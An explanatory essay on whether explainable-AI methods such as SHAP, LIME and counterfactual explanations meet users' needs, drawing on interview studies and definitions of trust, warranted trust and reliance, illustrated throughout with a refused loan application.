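# Whether Explainable AI Meets the Trust and Transparency Needs of Its Users

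## What explainable AI produces and why critics say it falls short

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that produce a human-readable account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive rules from examples. A lender might supply the records of past borrowers and get back a formula that predicts who will repay. XAI became a distinct research field in the second half of the 2010s, as such formulas spread into lending, medicine and hiring and became too complicated for anyone to read. Its supporters expected that people who could see the reasons behind an output would know when to trust it. Critics reply that the methods seldom give users what they need to make that judgment.

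A model that people can't read is usually called a "black box". *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, uses the term for a model too complicated for even expert users to understand fully. Some writers also use it for models that are simple enough to follow but that their owners keep private. XAI deals mainly with the complex kind. Most of its methods are post-hoc, which means they produce an explanation after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly.

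### One loan refusal, explained four ways

Suppose a lender's model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning repayment is more likely, and the lender approves applications that score 0.50 or above. The average applicant scores 0.60. One applicant scores 0.42, and the lender refuses the loan. The model combines hundreds of small decision rules, so a printout of it would not help the applicant or the loan officer.

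One way to explain the refusal is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Here the attributions are −0.12 for missed payments, −0.10 for existing debt and +0.04 for income. Added to the average, they give the applicant's score exactly:

0.60 − 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.42

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed this form of explanation, which they named SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP expresses a model's output for one case as a sum, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where φ₀ is the average output and each other φ is the contribution of one of the m inputs.

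The gap of −0.18 is hard to divide among the inputs because the effect of one fact often depends on the others. SHAP handles this by adding the facts about the applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the expected score that each fact produces. If missed payments are added before debt, they lower the expected score by 0.08. If debt is already included, they lower it by 0.16, because in this model missed payments count more heavily against someone who owes a lot. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the attribution for missed payments is the average, −0.12. Debt lowers the score by 0.06 when it is added before missed payments and by 0.14 when it is added after them, so its attribution is −0.10. Income adds 0.04 wherever it falls in the order.

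The averaging rule comes from game theory, where the economist's problem was how to share a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only additive rule with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the contributions add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input matters more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

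Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation. With twenty inputs, there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown facts, so practical versions estimate them from samples. Many also assume that the inputs are independent, which debt and missed payments probably are not.

The −0.12 attributed to missed payments is their share of the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score. An applicant might misread it as meaning that the score would have been 0.54 without the missed payments. In this model, the expected score for someone with the same debt and income and an unknown payment record is 0.58. Finding out what a different application would have scored requires running the model again.

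LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also produces a list of weighted inputs, by another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model at all, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For the refused loan, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Make a large number of altered copies of the application, each with some entries changed. (For a text, LIME removes words; for an image, it greys out patches.)
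2. Run the lender's model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the recorded scores as well as possible, with the closest copies counting most.

The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues express the trade-off as a sum to minimise, L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly the simple formula g imitates the model f in the neighbourhood π, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME relies on the idea that a straight line can match a curve closely over a short stretch. Its formula is still an approximation within the neighbourhood, and might put this applicant at 0.44 where the model gave 0.42. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply close to the case in question,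 there may be no faithful simple formula. Lundberg and Lee later showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields the SHAP values with one particular choice of weights in the third step and no penalty for complexity.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, without giving any weights. For example, if the applicant had owed £9,000 instead of £14,000, with everything else the same, the score would have been 0.51 and the lender would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for people subject to automated decisions. Its ideal is the smallest change that produces the desired result, though it adds that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one, partly because some facts are easier to change than others. An applicant can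 pay down a debt but cannot undo a payment missed last year. A counterfactual describes how the model's output depends on the facts it receives, but it is not evidence that paying down debt makes a person more likely to repay.

The fourth option is to show the applicant a similar past case, such as a borrower in the model's training data who had the same number of missed payments and nearly the same debt, and who defaulted. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, list such case-based explanations alongside attributions. They also describe a "demographic" style, which gives statistics on how people in the applicant's categories fared. Past cases are appealing because they are concrete, but the applicant has to guess which similarities mattered.

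All four explanations of the refusal are local, meaning that each concerns a single output. Global methods describe how the model behaves across all applicants, for example by plotting how the average score changes as debt rises. For images, the most common form of attribution is the saliency map, a heatmap over the picture that shows which regions contributed most to the output.

### Explainable, interpretable and transparent

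Writers use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" loosely, and some arguments about XAI are really about vocabulary. The Royal Society says "interpretable" implies some understanding of how the technology works, "explainable" implies that a wider range of users can understand why or how it reached a conclusion, and "transparent" implies some access to the data or the algorithm. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, associating interpretability with "how" a model decided and explainability with "why".

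The loan example shows how interpretability, explanation and transparency differ. If the lender replaced its model with a points table (minus ten for each missed payment, plus five for a steady job), the model would be interpretable, because anyone could follow the computation and get the same total. If the lender kept the complex model but sent the applicant the list of attributions, the decision would come with an explanation, but the model would be no easier to follow. If the lender published the model's code, training data and test results, the system would be transparent. Few applicants would understand the material, but an outside expert could use it to check how often the model is wrong.

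Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use these terms differently in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They call a model transparent when its internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible, which others call interpretable. They also define XAI narrowly, as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of variable importance to explain a black-box model. Under that definition, an explanation that matched its model completely would not count as XAI, because the model would then be interpretable and need no separate explanation. Here, "transparency" still means access to information about how a system was built and works, including its code, data and test results.

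### The promise: appropriate trust

Critics judge XAI by a standard that comes from the field's largest early sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA set the goal of creating a set of machine-learning techniques that would "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation.

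A loan officer who trusts a model appropriately follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, so an explanation that only raised confidence across the board would not be enough. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and therefore needs to understand its rationale. One example is an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's alerts to investigate further, knowing that many are false alarms. Explanations were supposed to give such users a sense of the system's strengths and weaknesses and of how it would behave in new situations.

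Gunning and Aha also held that automatic measures could not settle whether an explanation works. Researchers would need to run experiments on people, measuring their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance and whether their trust was appropriate. The programme planned to compare users who received explanations with users who received partial explanations or none. Testing XAI on users was therefore a requirement of the programme from the start, before critics called for it.

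The inventors of the main methods had similar hopes. Lundberg and Lee open their paper by claiming that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and offer LIME to help with both. In their best-known demonstration, a program sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts that contained "Posting" belonged to the atheism group. Someone who saw only the 94% would have had good reason to trust the program, but would have been wrong to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

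### The argument against XAI

The case against XAI as a service to users has four premises:

1. Users need information that lets them judge when to rely on a system, act on its output or contest it.
2. Most XAI methods supply something else, and often supply it inaccurately.
3. In experiments, the explanations do not reliably improve people's decisions.
4. The field seldom tests its methods on people, and finds small effects when it does.

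The conclusion is that XAI, as researchers and companies now practise it, does not meet its users' needs.

Two papers make most of this case. The first is *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, by Rozario and Čevora (2023), practitioners at the London firm Arca Blanca. They accept that XAI helps developers, who can use attributions to find out what a model has picked up from its data, as when LIME exposed the message headers. Their complaint is about giving the same output to people who use the finished system. Those people want a reason in the everyday sense, and what counts as a sufficient reason varies with the listener. They remark that "quantum physics" is enough to explain a famous experiment to one of them but not to the other. They would rather base trust on thorough testing, and on enough transparency for outsiders to repeat the tests.

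Afroogh and colleagues go further and call for a "paradigm shift" away from XAI. Their paper has nearly fifty authors from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Following DARPA, they treat user trust as the field's primary objective, and they set aside interpretable models and XAI's benefits to developers. Within that scope, they argue that an explanation that captures everything a complex model does will be too complicated for its users, while one simple enough to follow will omit or misstate what the model did. They conclude that better techniques cannot solve this problem, and they propose that qualified experts verify what AI systems produce so that users can rely on the results without an explanation.

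The premise about users' needs follows closely from DARPA's aim. DARPA had in mind operators and analysts who work with a system, and the premise adds people who only receive its decisions, such as the refused applicant. The applicant may want grounds to dispute the lender's decision or advice on how to get a different one next time. Wachter and colleagues name both as purposes of explanation, along with understanding why the decision was made. Afroogh and colleagues also say that explanations should allow users to contest incorrect decisions.

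The loan officer's three attributions explain how the model got from 0.60 to 0.42. They do not show whether 0.42 is a good estimate for this applicant, which is what the officer wants to know. Afroogh and colleagues point out that if LIME marks age as important to a loan decision, the reader still cannot tell whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for some other fact, or reflects a bias in past lending. Rozario and Čevora give the example of a heatmap over a chest X-ray, which marks the region behind a finding of pneumonia without showing what in that region led to it. Separately, both papers cite studies in which explanations misdescribed the model they were supposed to explain.

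Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Rozario and Čevora report that some users in their own projects came to prefer the XAI tool's simple output to the model itself because it tended to confirm what they already believed, even though it was considerably less accurate. Other users mistook the attributions for causes. Rozario and Čevora mention these cases only in passing and don't say how many projects or people were involved, so the cases illustrate how an explanation can mislead but not how often this happens.

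Critics were already complaining about missing tests in 2018, when Binns and colleagues observed that many explanation methods had never been evaluated with users, and that existing evaluations often tested only whether people could predict a model's output or answer questions about its logic. In 2025, Paterakis and colleagues wrote that there was still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, adds that case studies of XAI at work on real problems are lacking. The claim about small effects, by contrast, needs support from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

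Neither of the two main papers reports an experiment. Afroogh and colleagues describe theirs as a position paper and argue from published research, while Rozario and Čevora also draw on their own experience. The argument is therefore only as strong as the studies behind it, and its parts need different kinds of study. An explanation could misdescribe its model and still improve people's decisions, or describe it perfectly and change nothing, so evidence about its accuracy doesn't establish whether it is useful. The last two premises are also in some tension, because if researchers have seldom tested explanations on people, there are fewer experiments to support the conclusion that explanations fail them.

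## What users ask for when they ask for an explanation

The first premise is about what users need, and "users" covers people with very different tasks. In the loan example, the developers who built the lender's model have to find out what it learned from past borrowers and fix any errors in what it learned. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score on each application. The applicant, who may never see the system, has to decide whether to dispute the refusal or what to change before applying again. Consumers use AI products for their own purposes, such as identifying a bird from a photo. They have to judge whether an answer is good enough for their intended use, and it helps if they know how to get a better one.

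Information that serves one of these groups can be useless to another. *Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings commentary by Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts a developer who might study dashboards of a model's behaviour under many hypothetical conditions with a person who may only want to know that a late payment lowered their credit score. Needs also vary within a group. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners at international media organisations, cites earlier work in which engineers debugging models needed different explanations depending on their background and task.

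### Why this and not that

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an influential account of what people want from an explanation, surveys more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy on how people explain things to one another. Miller complained that XAI researchers had mostly relied on their own intuitions instead of this research. The survey's central finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, usually one they had expected. The event that happened is the "fact" and the one that didn't is the "foil".

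People who ask why something happened often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the question is why she didn't leave the door closed, but a poor one if the question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either.

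"Why did you refuse my loan?" has the same ambiguity. The applicant may want to know why the lender refused instead of approving, why it refused this application but approved a colleague's, or why it refused now after approving a similar loan last year. The answer about the colleague depends on how the two applications differ. The change since last year may have nothing to do with the applicant if the lender has replaced its model. A SHAP list compares the applicant with the average applicant, but someone who expected a loan wants to know why their score missed the cut-off by 0.08. A counterfactual comes closer to answering that because it starts from the outcome the applicant wanted.

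Miller also found that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the whole causal history of an event, and they are adept at picking one or two causes from many, though their biases influence the choice. The foil also narrows the choice. One of Miller's examples is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, one need only mention that the animal has six legs. Its eyes and wings would matter only in a complete account of what makes it a beetle. People also find statistics less satisfying than causes, and they treat explanation as a conversation, in which the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. By this standard, a loan officer or applicant who receives a list of everything that affected a score still has to construct an explanation from it.

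Most of this evidence concerns people explaining events and each other's behaviour. Applying it to AI rests partly on an argument that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same terms. Some direct support comes from user studies by Lim and Dey, cited by Miller, in which people using software that adapts to its surroundings often asked "Why not…?" questions. But the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, deny that every why-question contrasts what happened with an alternative, since someone who is merely curious may want the unbroken chain of causes. A developer looking for a fault may well want that too.

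### What the interview studies found

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, took up the idea that an explanation answers a question. (This Miller is Sarah Miller, not the author of the review.) They worked out which questions existing XAI methods could answer, added questions about a system's data, output and performance, and arrived at a "question bank" of nine types. Applied to the loan, it looks like this:

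| Type of question | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What records did the lender train the model on? | A description of the data |
| Output | What does a score of 0.42 mean, and what should I do with it? | A description of the system and its purpose |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Test results |
| How | What does the model weigh most heavily overall? | Global methods, such as an approximate set of rules |
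| Why | Why did this applicant get 0.42? | Feature attributions or similar cases |
| Why not | Why didn't the lender approve the loan? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What would the score be with less debt? | Running the model again with a changed input |
| How to be that | What would have to change for approval? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How much more debt could an approved applicant carry? | A rule that holds for cases like this one |

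The questions about input, output and performance ask for transparency, and no attribution or heatmap answers them.

The researchers then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM. Each practitioner listed the questions their users asked, went through the question bank and, if time allowed, ranked the question types. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what experiences other people had with it.

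Users of every product asked why the system had given a particular output, typically after a surprise, and this was often their top question. That fits Miller's account of foils, as does a complaint about LIME from a practitioner who worked on a sales inventory tool. LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast to an item's boot cut, but the practitioner wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Others described users who wanted reasons they could act on. A supply-chain manager can do nothing about weather that will delay a delivery, but might be able to deal with a smaller cause by making a quick phone call. A designer of a clinical tool thought that doctors had little use for the system's rationale for a treatment, because they already know how to choose treatments and need help with everything around that choice.

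Questions about performance repeatedly ranked lowest, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. The practitioners hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users find them hard to interpret and a model may do worse on a customer's data than in testing. They thought users would rather know whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose. Rozario and Čevora want rigorous testing to replace explanation as the basis of trust, but test results in their usual form may not give users what they ask for either.

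The study's main weakness, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge, is that designers spoke on behalf of their users. The designers all worked for the same company, mostly on products for high-stakes tasks. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao's group used the method with nine doctors and research nurses, asking them what questions a system for predicting adverse health events would have to answer. But *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found that although many papers mentioned the question bank, only a few had used it to study users' needs empirically.

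For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The group included both ornithologists and people who knew nothing about birds, and their experience with AI ranged from not knowing that Merlin used it to working with it every day. In hour-long sessions, the researchers asked participants what they wanted to know about the app and showed them four styles of explanation: a heatmap over the photo, similar example photos, a list of named visual concepts, and a match between parts of the photo and parts of typical birds.

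Participants with a strong background in AI or a keen interest in birds wanted more detail about the system. All 20 wanted information that would help them work with the app. They planned to use explanations to decide when to believe an identification, learn to recognise birds without the app, take photos it could handle better and give its developers useful feedback. They preferred the explanations that broke the bird into parts, which resembled how people explain an identification to each other.

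The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so all four explanations were mock-ups. The study therefore shows what people hoped to do with explanations, but not whether real ones would have let them do it. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the same interviews, reports that participants trusted the app in general but still checked individual identifications before accepting them.

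Explanations often haven't reached the people outside an organisation who might want them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2019) reports two sets of interviews. The first, of around twenty interviews, covered what data scientists who weren't yet using XAI hoped to get from it. The second was with people whose organisations were using it, roughly 30 people at 20 organisations according to Brookings. Most of these organisations' deployments served their own engineers, who used explanations as a sanity check and to find spurious correlations of the kind LIME exposed in the sorting of online posts. Interviewees said that privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good explanations in real time made it hard to offer them to end users. Many organisations were also unclear about what the explanations were for.

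So part of the mismatch is that XAI fails to deliver anything, which is a different fault from delivering the wrong thing. XAI does not clearly serve even developers, whom critics usually count as satisfied. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused XAI tools.

### Clinicians and patients

Much of the newer work on users' needs comes from medicine. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and act on it in their work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. Clinicians also learned by trying systems out, which gave them a practical understanding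 of the tools that they had not got from documents.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of 14 clinicians in Australian critical care, adds that the need for an explanation depends on the decision. One nurse saw less need for a complicated explanation when a system assigns a patient a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that a doctor might confuse with another lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

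Healthcare professionals may base their trust more on clinical validation and algorithmic bias than on explainability. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six of them and collected questionnaires from 41, and both factors ranked above explainability, roughly as Rozario and Čevora would predict. Yet the same professionals consistently asked for explanations as a tool to support them. Merlin's users also had purposes well beyond deciding whether to trust the app. Afroogh and colleagues judge XAI by user trust alone, but an explanation could fail that test and still give people something they want.

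Doctors and patients may also want different things from the same system. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, covers a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. One plausible reason is that patients, like loan applicants, want to know what would have led to a different result. However, satisfaction is a weak measure, and the diagnoses did not affect the stand-ins personally.

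These samples are small, so they are better at showing which needs exist than how common each one is. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* says that research has still not established which types of explanation clinicians value most. The bigger gap concerns people like the refused applicant, because none of these studies interviewed anyone whom a real system had turned down. The part of the first premise about contesting decisions therefore rests mainly on legal and ethical arguments, while the parts about relying on an output and acting on it have direct but limited support from interviews.

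### What XAI systems offer

One attempt to describe the supply side comes from the psychologist Robert Hoffman, whose work Afroogh and colleagues summarise. Starting from 165 articles, Hoffman's analysis selected 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021, admitting only those that generated actual explanations by machine. It sorted what they offered into seven kinds:

1. basic surface features of the case;
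2. instances where the AI succeeds;
3. instances where it fails;
4. the AI's reasoning;
5. a diagnosis of its failures;
6. exploration, in which users can investigate the system for themselves;
7. interactive adaptation, in which the explanation develops through exchange with the user.

Interactive adaptation helped users most in making sense of a system, but it was the kind of interaction that the systems used least. Most offered the more basic kinds or did not interact with the user at all.

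Judging by the interviews, a fixed list of attributions, which belongs at the simple end of the scale, looks like a poor match for what users need. A loan officer who must decide when to overrule the score would want examples of the model's failures and some idea of what causes them. An applicant who wants to know why the lender approved a colleague needs to be able to ask that. The list doesn't include the information the officer would want or let the applicant ask questions.

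Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the underlying mistake is trying to explain black boxes, and that the field should verify outputs or build interpretable models instead. Hoffman's result doesn't require that conclusion. If the most helpful kind of explanation is also the rarest, a natural response is to build more of it. The sample also ends in 2021, before chatbots made follow-up questions easy, and counting the kinds of explanation that systems offer cannot show how much users missed the other kinds.

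Several hundred algorithms now generate counterfactual explanations, according to *Imaginative Thought*, a review that covers the psychology of counterfactuals, so the problem is not always a lack of methods. When Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, they found that commercial products seldom included these explanations, and the designers could recall only three user questions that called for one. Liao and colleagues suggest that people might ask for them more if they knew they were available, so the number of requests partly reflects what people have already seen.

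Some researchers now start from the way people in a trade explain their judgments. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, argue that attributions, plots and logical rules mainly suit engineers and data scientists, and they borrow a method from estate agents. An appraiser takes the price of a similar house and adjusts it for each difference. Their system explains an AI's valuation in the same way, changing one attribute of the comparison house at a time and tracking the model's estimate at each step. In their user studies, participants were more accurate with these adjusted examples than with unadjusted ones or with simpler straight-line adjustments. House buyers and sellers already think in comparisons, so the method may not transfer to a task such as reading a chest X-ray.

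### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

People can ask for something that does them no good. Their requests, which the discussion so far has used as a guide to their needs, are therefore an imperfect one. For example, some of Rozario and Čevora's clients preferred a simple XAI output that confirmed their beliefs to the more accurate model. They resemble a loan officer who stops running the lender's model and scores new applicants from the short list of attributions for a previous applicant. Other clients mistook attributions for causes, as expected from Miller's review, since people look for causes in an explanation. Rozario and Čevora themselves call these observations anecdotes.

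There are hints of the same thing in the Australian study, where one doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", meaning what the doctor already took to be correct. An explanation chosen for that reason will be least likely to change a doctor's mind when the doctor is wrong. But other clinicians in the study said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider, so a preference for familiar reasons doesn't have to be harmful.

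A Nature Medicine study, summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, provides stronger evidence. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its conclusions in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was correct, and the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. Lay users say they want plain-language explanations, but in this study the explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad.

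People can also say they trust one arrangement most but prefer another. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a survey using hypothetical cases, participants most trusted a doctor working alone and least trusted a doctor with AI support, but they preferred a doctor using a rule-based risk score.

The objection weakens any argument that users need something because they ask for it, whether a critic or a defender of XAI makes that argument. The interviews are still good evidence of the tasks people are trying to do, such as deciding whether to make the phone call or retake the photo, but they are much weaker evidence of which explanation would help. To find that out, researchers have to watch people do the task with and without an explanation.

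### Trusting whoever built it

Many people may not want to judge the system at all, which is a different challenge to the premise. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a study by Cech and Wagner in Seestadt Aspern, a district of Vienna, where residents and a local mobility laboratory created a digital platform that showed each person's carbon footprint. It included a detailed account of its data sources, calculations and limitations. Participants said they valued the account, but it had little effect on their experience of the platform or their intention to use it. They trusted the platform largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a profit-seeking company.

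Clinicians describe something similar in patients. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), clinicians broadly agreed that patients want accurate systems that their clinicians can trust, and want a clinician to be responsible for the result. One said that explaining things to patients made them more anxious nine times out of ten. These are clinicians' impressions, and clinicians have some interest in believing that patients would rather leave matters to them. Mingels and Penders report that the Dutch clinicians they interviewed also delegated, largely leaving trust and accountability to their institutions, but said those institutions gave them limited support when an AI tool was uncertain or wrong.

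The Vienna case is an easy test, because the residents had helped to design the platform and a wrong footprint would have done them little harm. Someone refused a loan has no such reason to trust the lender, and may want an explanation precisely because the lender built the system. Even when people rely on the maker's reputation, somebody still has to be able to notice mistakes. University researchers can get a carbon calculation wrong, and a resident who trusted them for being researchers would have had little reason to check the figures.

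## Trust, justified trust and reliance

The Vienna residents' trust rested mainly on who had built the platform. DARPA's phrase "appropriately trust" sets a higher standard. Judging whether XAI meets it requires distinguishing between people's confidence in a system, the quality of the system, and what people do with its output.

### Trust and trustworthiness

An influential definition of trust comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A loan officer who uses a model's credit score is vulnerable because the borrower may default. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use the same example and add that the officer must know the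 score could be wrong and must care if it is. Someone who tries the lender's model on made-up applications risks nothing, so trust doesn't come into it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. They judged that only two or three of the seven language datasets in ERASER, a collection researchers use to test explanations, involve tasks laborious and consequential enough for trust to be relevant.

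Trust is an attitude of the person, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, call a system trustworthy to a given person in a given context if it meets two conditions:

- **(a)** the system works properly in that context;
- **(b)** the person would be justified in believing (a), if they came to believe it.

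"Works properly" is deliberately vague in this definition. A hiring system, for example, has to be fair even if its specification doesn't mention fairness. Condition (b) has the odd result that a system can be trustworthy to one person but not to another. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to his friend the oncologist, who knows nothing about how it works. Jacovi and colleagues leave the observer out of their definition. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning some stated thing it should do, if it can do it.

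On either definition, people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Kästner and colleagues imagine a judge who puts great faith in a program for assessing defendants that is in fact racist. They also imagine the opposite case, in which an elderly driver who is suspicious of new technology won't trust a navigation system that reliably finds the best route.

The contract matters because "I trust this model" can mean several things. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance. If, for example, an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about salaried loan applicants and usually wrong about self-employed ones, a loan officer can anticipate when it will be right, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. They argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its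 correct outputs from its mistakes.

### Trust for the right reason

A person can trust a good system for a bad reason. Suppose an officer trusts a model because its screens look professional. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both polished screens and accurate models, so this officer will often be right. But the trust would survive if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose a test:

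1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model worse or better, or replace it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes when a system becomes less trustworthy, the more of that trust was warranted. If someone corrupted the calculations, the Vienna residents' trust probably wouldn't change unless they heard about the errors.

Warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning or from its behaviour, such as its test results or its record in use. Jacovi and colleagues compare the two sources to a doctor who cites respectable studies and a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Reasoning warrants trust if the user understands it correctly and finds that it matches their idea of good reasoning. It doesn't help users who don't know what good reasoning in the field looks like, even if the model is simple enough to read.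 A layperson may follow every step of a small medical decision tree and still not know whether to believe it.

Warranted trust is close to justified trust, meaning trust for which the person has good reasons, but trust can be justified without being warranted. Suppose an officer reads in a test report that the lender's model is right 85% of the time. The model is that accurate, but the supplier has sent the report for a different model by mistake. The officer has a good reason for a true belief, but would have received the same report if the lender's model had been useless, so the trust isn't warranted. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that trust caused by a model's trustworthiness isn't necessarily the right amount of trust. An officer's confidence might rise and fall with a model's accuracy and still be twenty percentage points too high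 throughout.

Lee and See use "calibration" for how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. They also define two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes with differences in capability. An officer who trusts a 90% accurate model about as much as a 60% accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system. An officer with one general opinion of the model has low specificity, which is a problem if the model is good on salaried applicants and bad on the self-employed.

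### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an officer whose employer requires staff to follow the score relies on it completely, even if they distrust it.

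Both too much and too little reliance can do damage. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, before running aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

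A loan officer can have the right amount of trust in a system and still rely on it badly. Suppose the officer knows that the model is right 80% of the time, so follows it on 80% of applications and overrules it on a random 20%. If the only possible answers are "will repay" and "will default", the officer will be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they had always followed the model. The officer's estimate of the model's accuracy is correct, but it doesn't help them tell which outputs to doubt.

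### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Much of XAI rests on an assumption that Kästner and colleagues call the "explainability-trust hypothesis", that explainability "is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". They quote similar claims from a dozen publications, and more cautious claims about appropriate trust from several others. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found the same general assumption that explainability or transparency would "build trust". The papers rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

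The experiments that Kästner and colleagues cite are mixed. Some found that explanations raised trust, others found no effect, and a few found a drop. In one, by Kizilcec and colleagues, too much information eroded trust. Kästner and colleagues offer three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise it:

- The person already trusts the system as much as possible.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
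- The person can't understand the explanation, or can't use it to evaluate the system.

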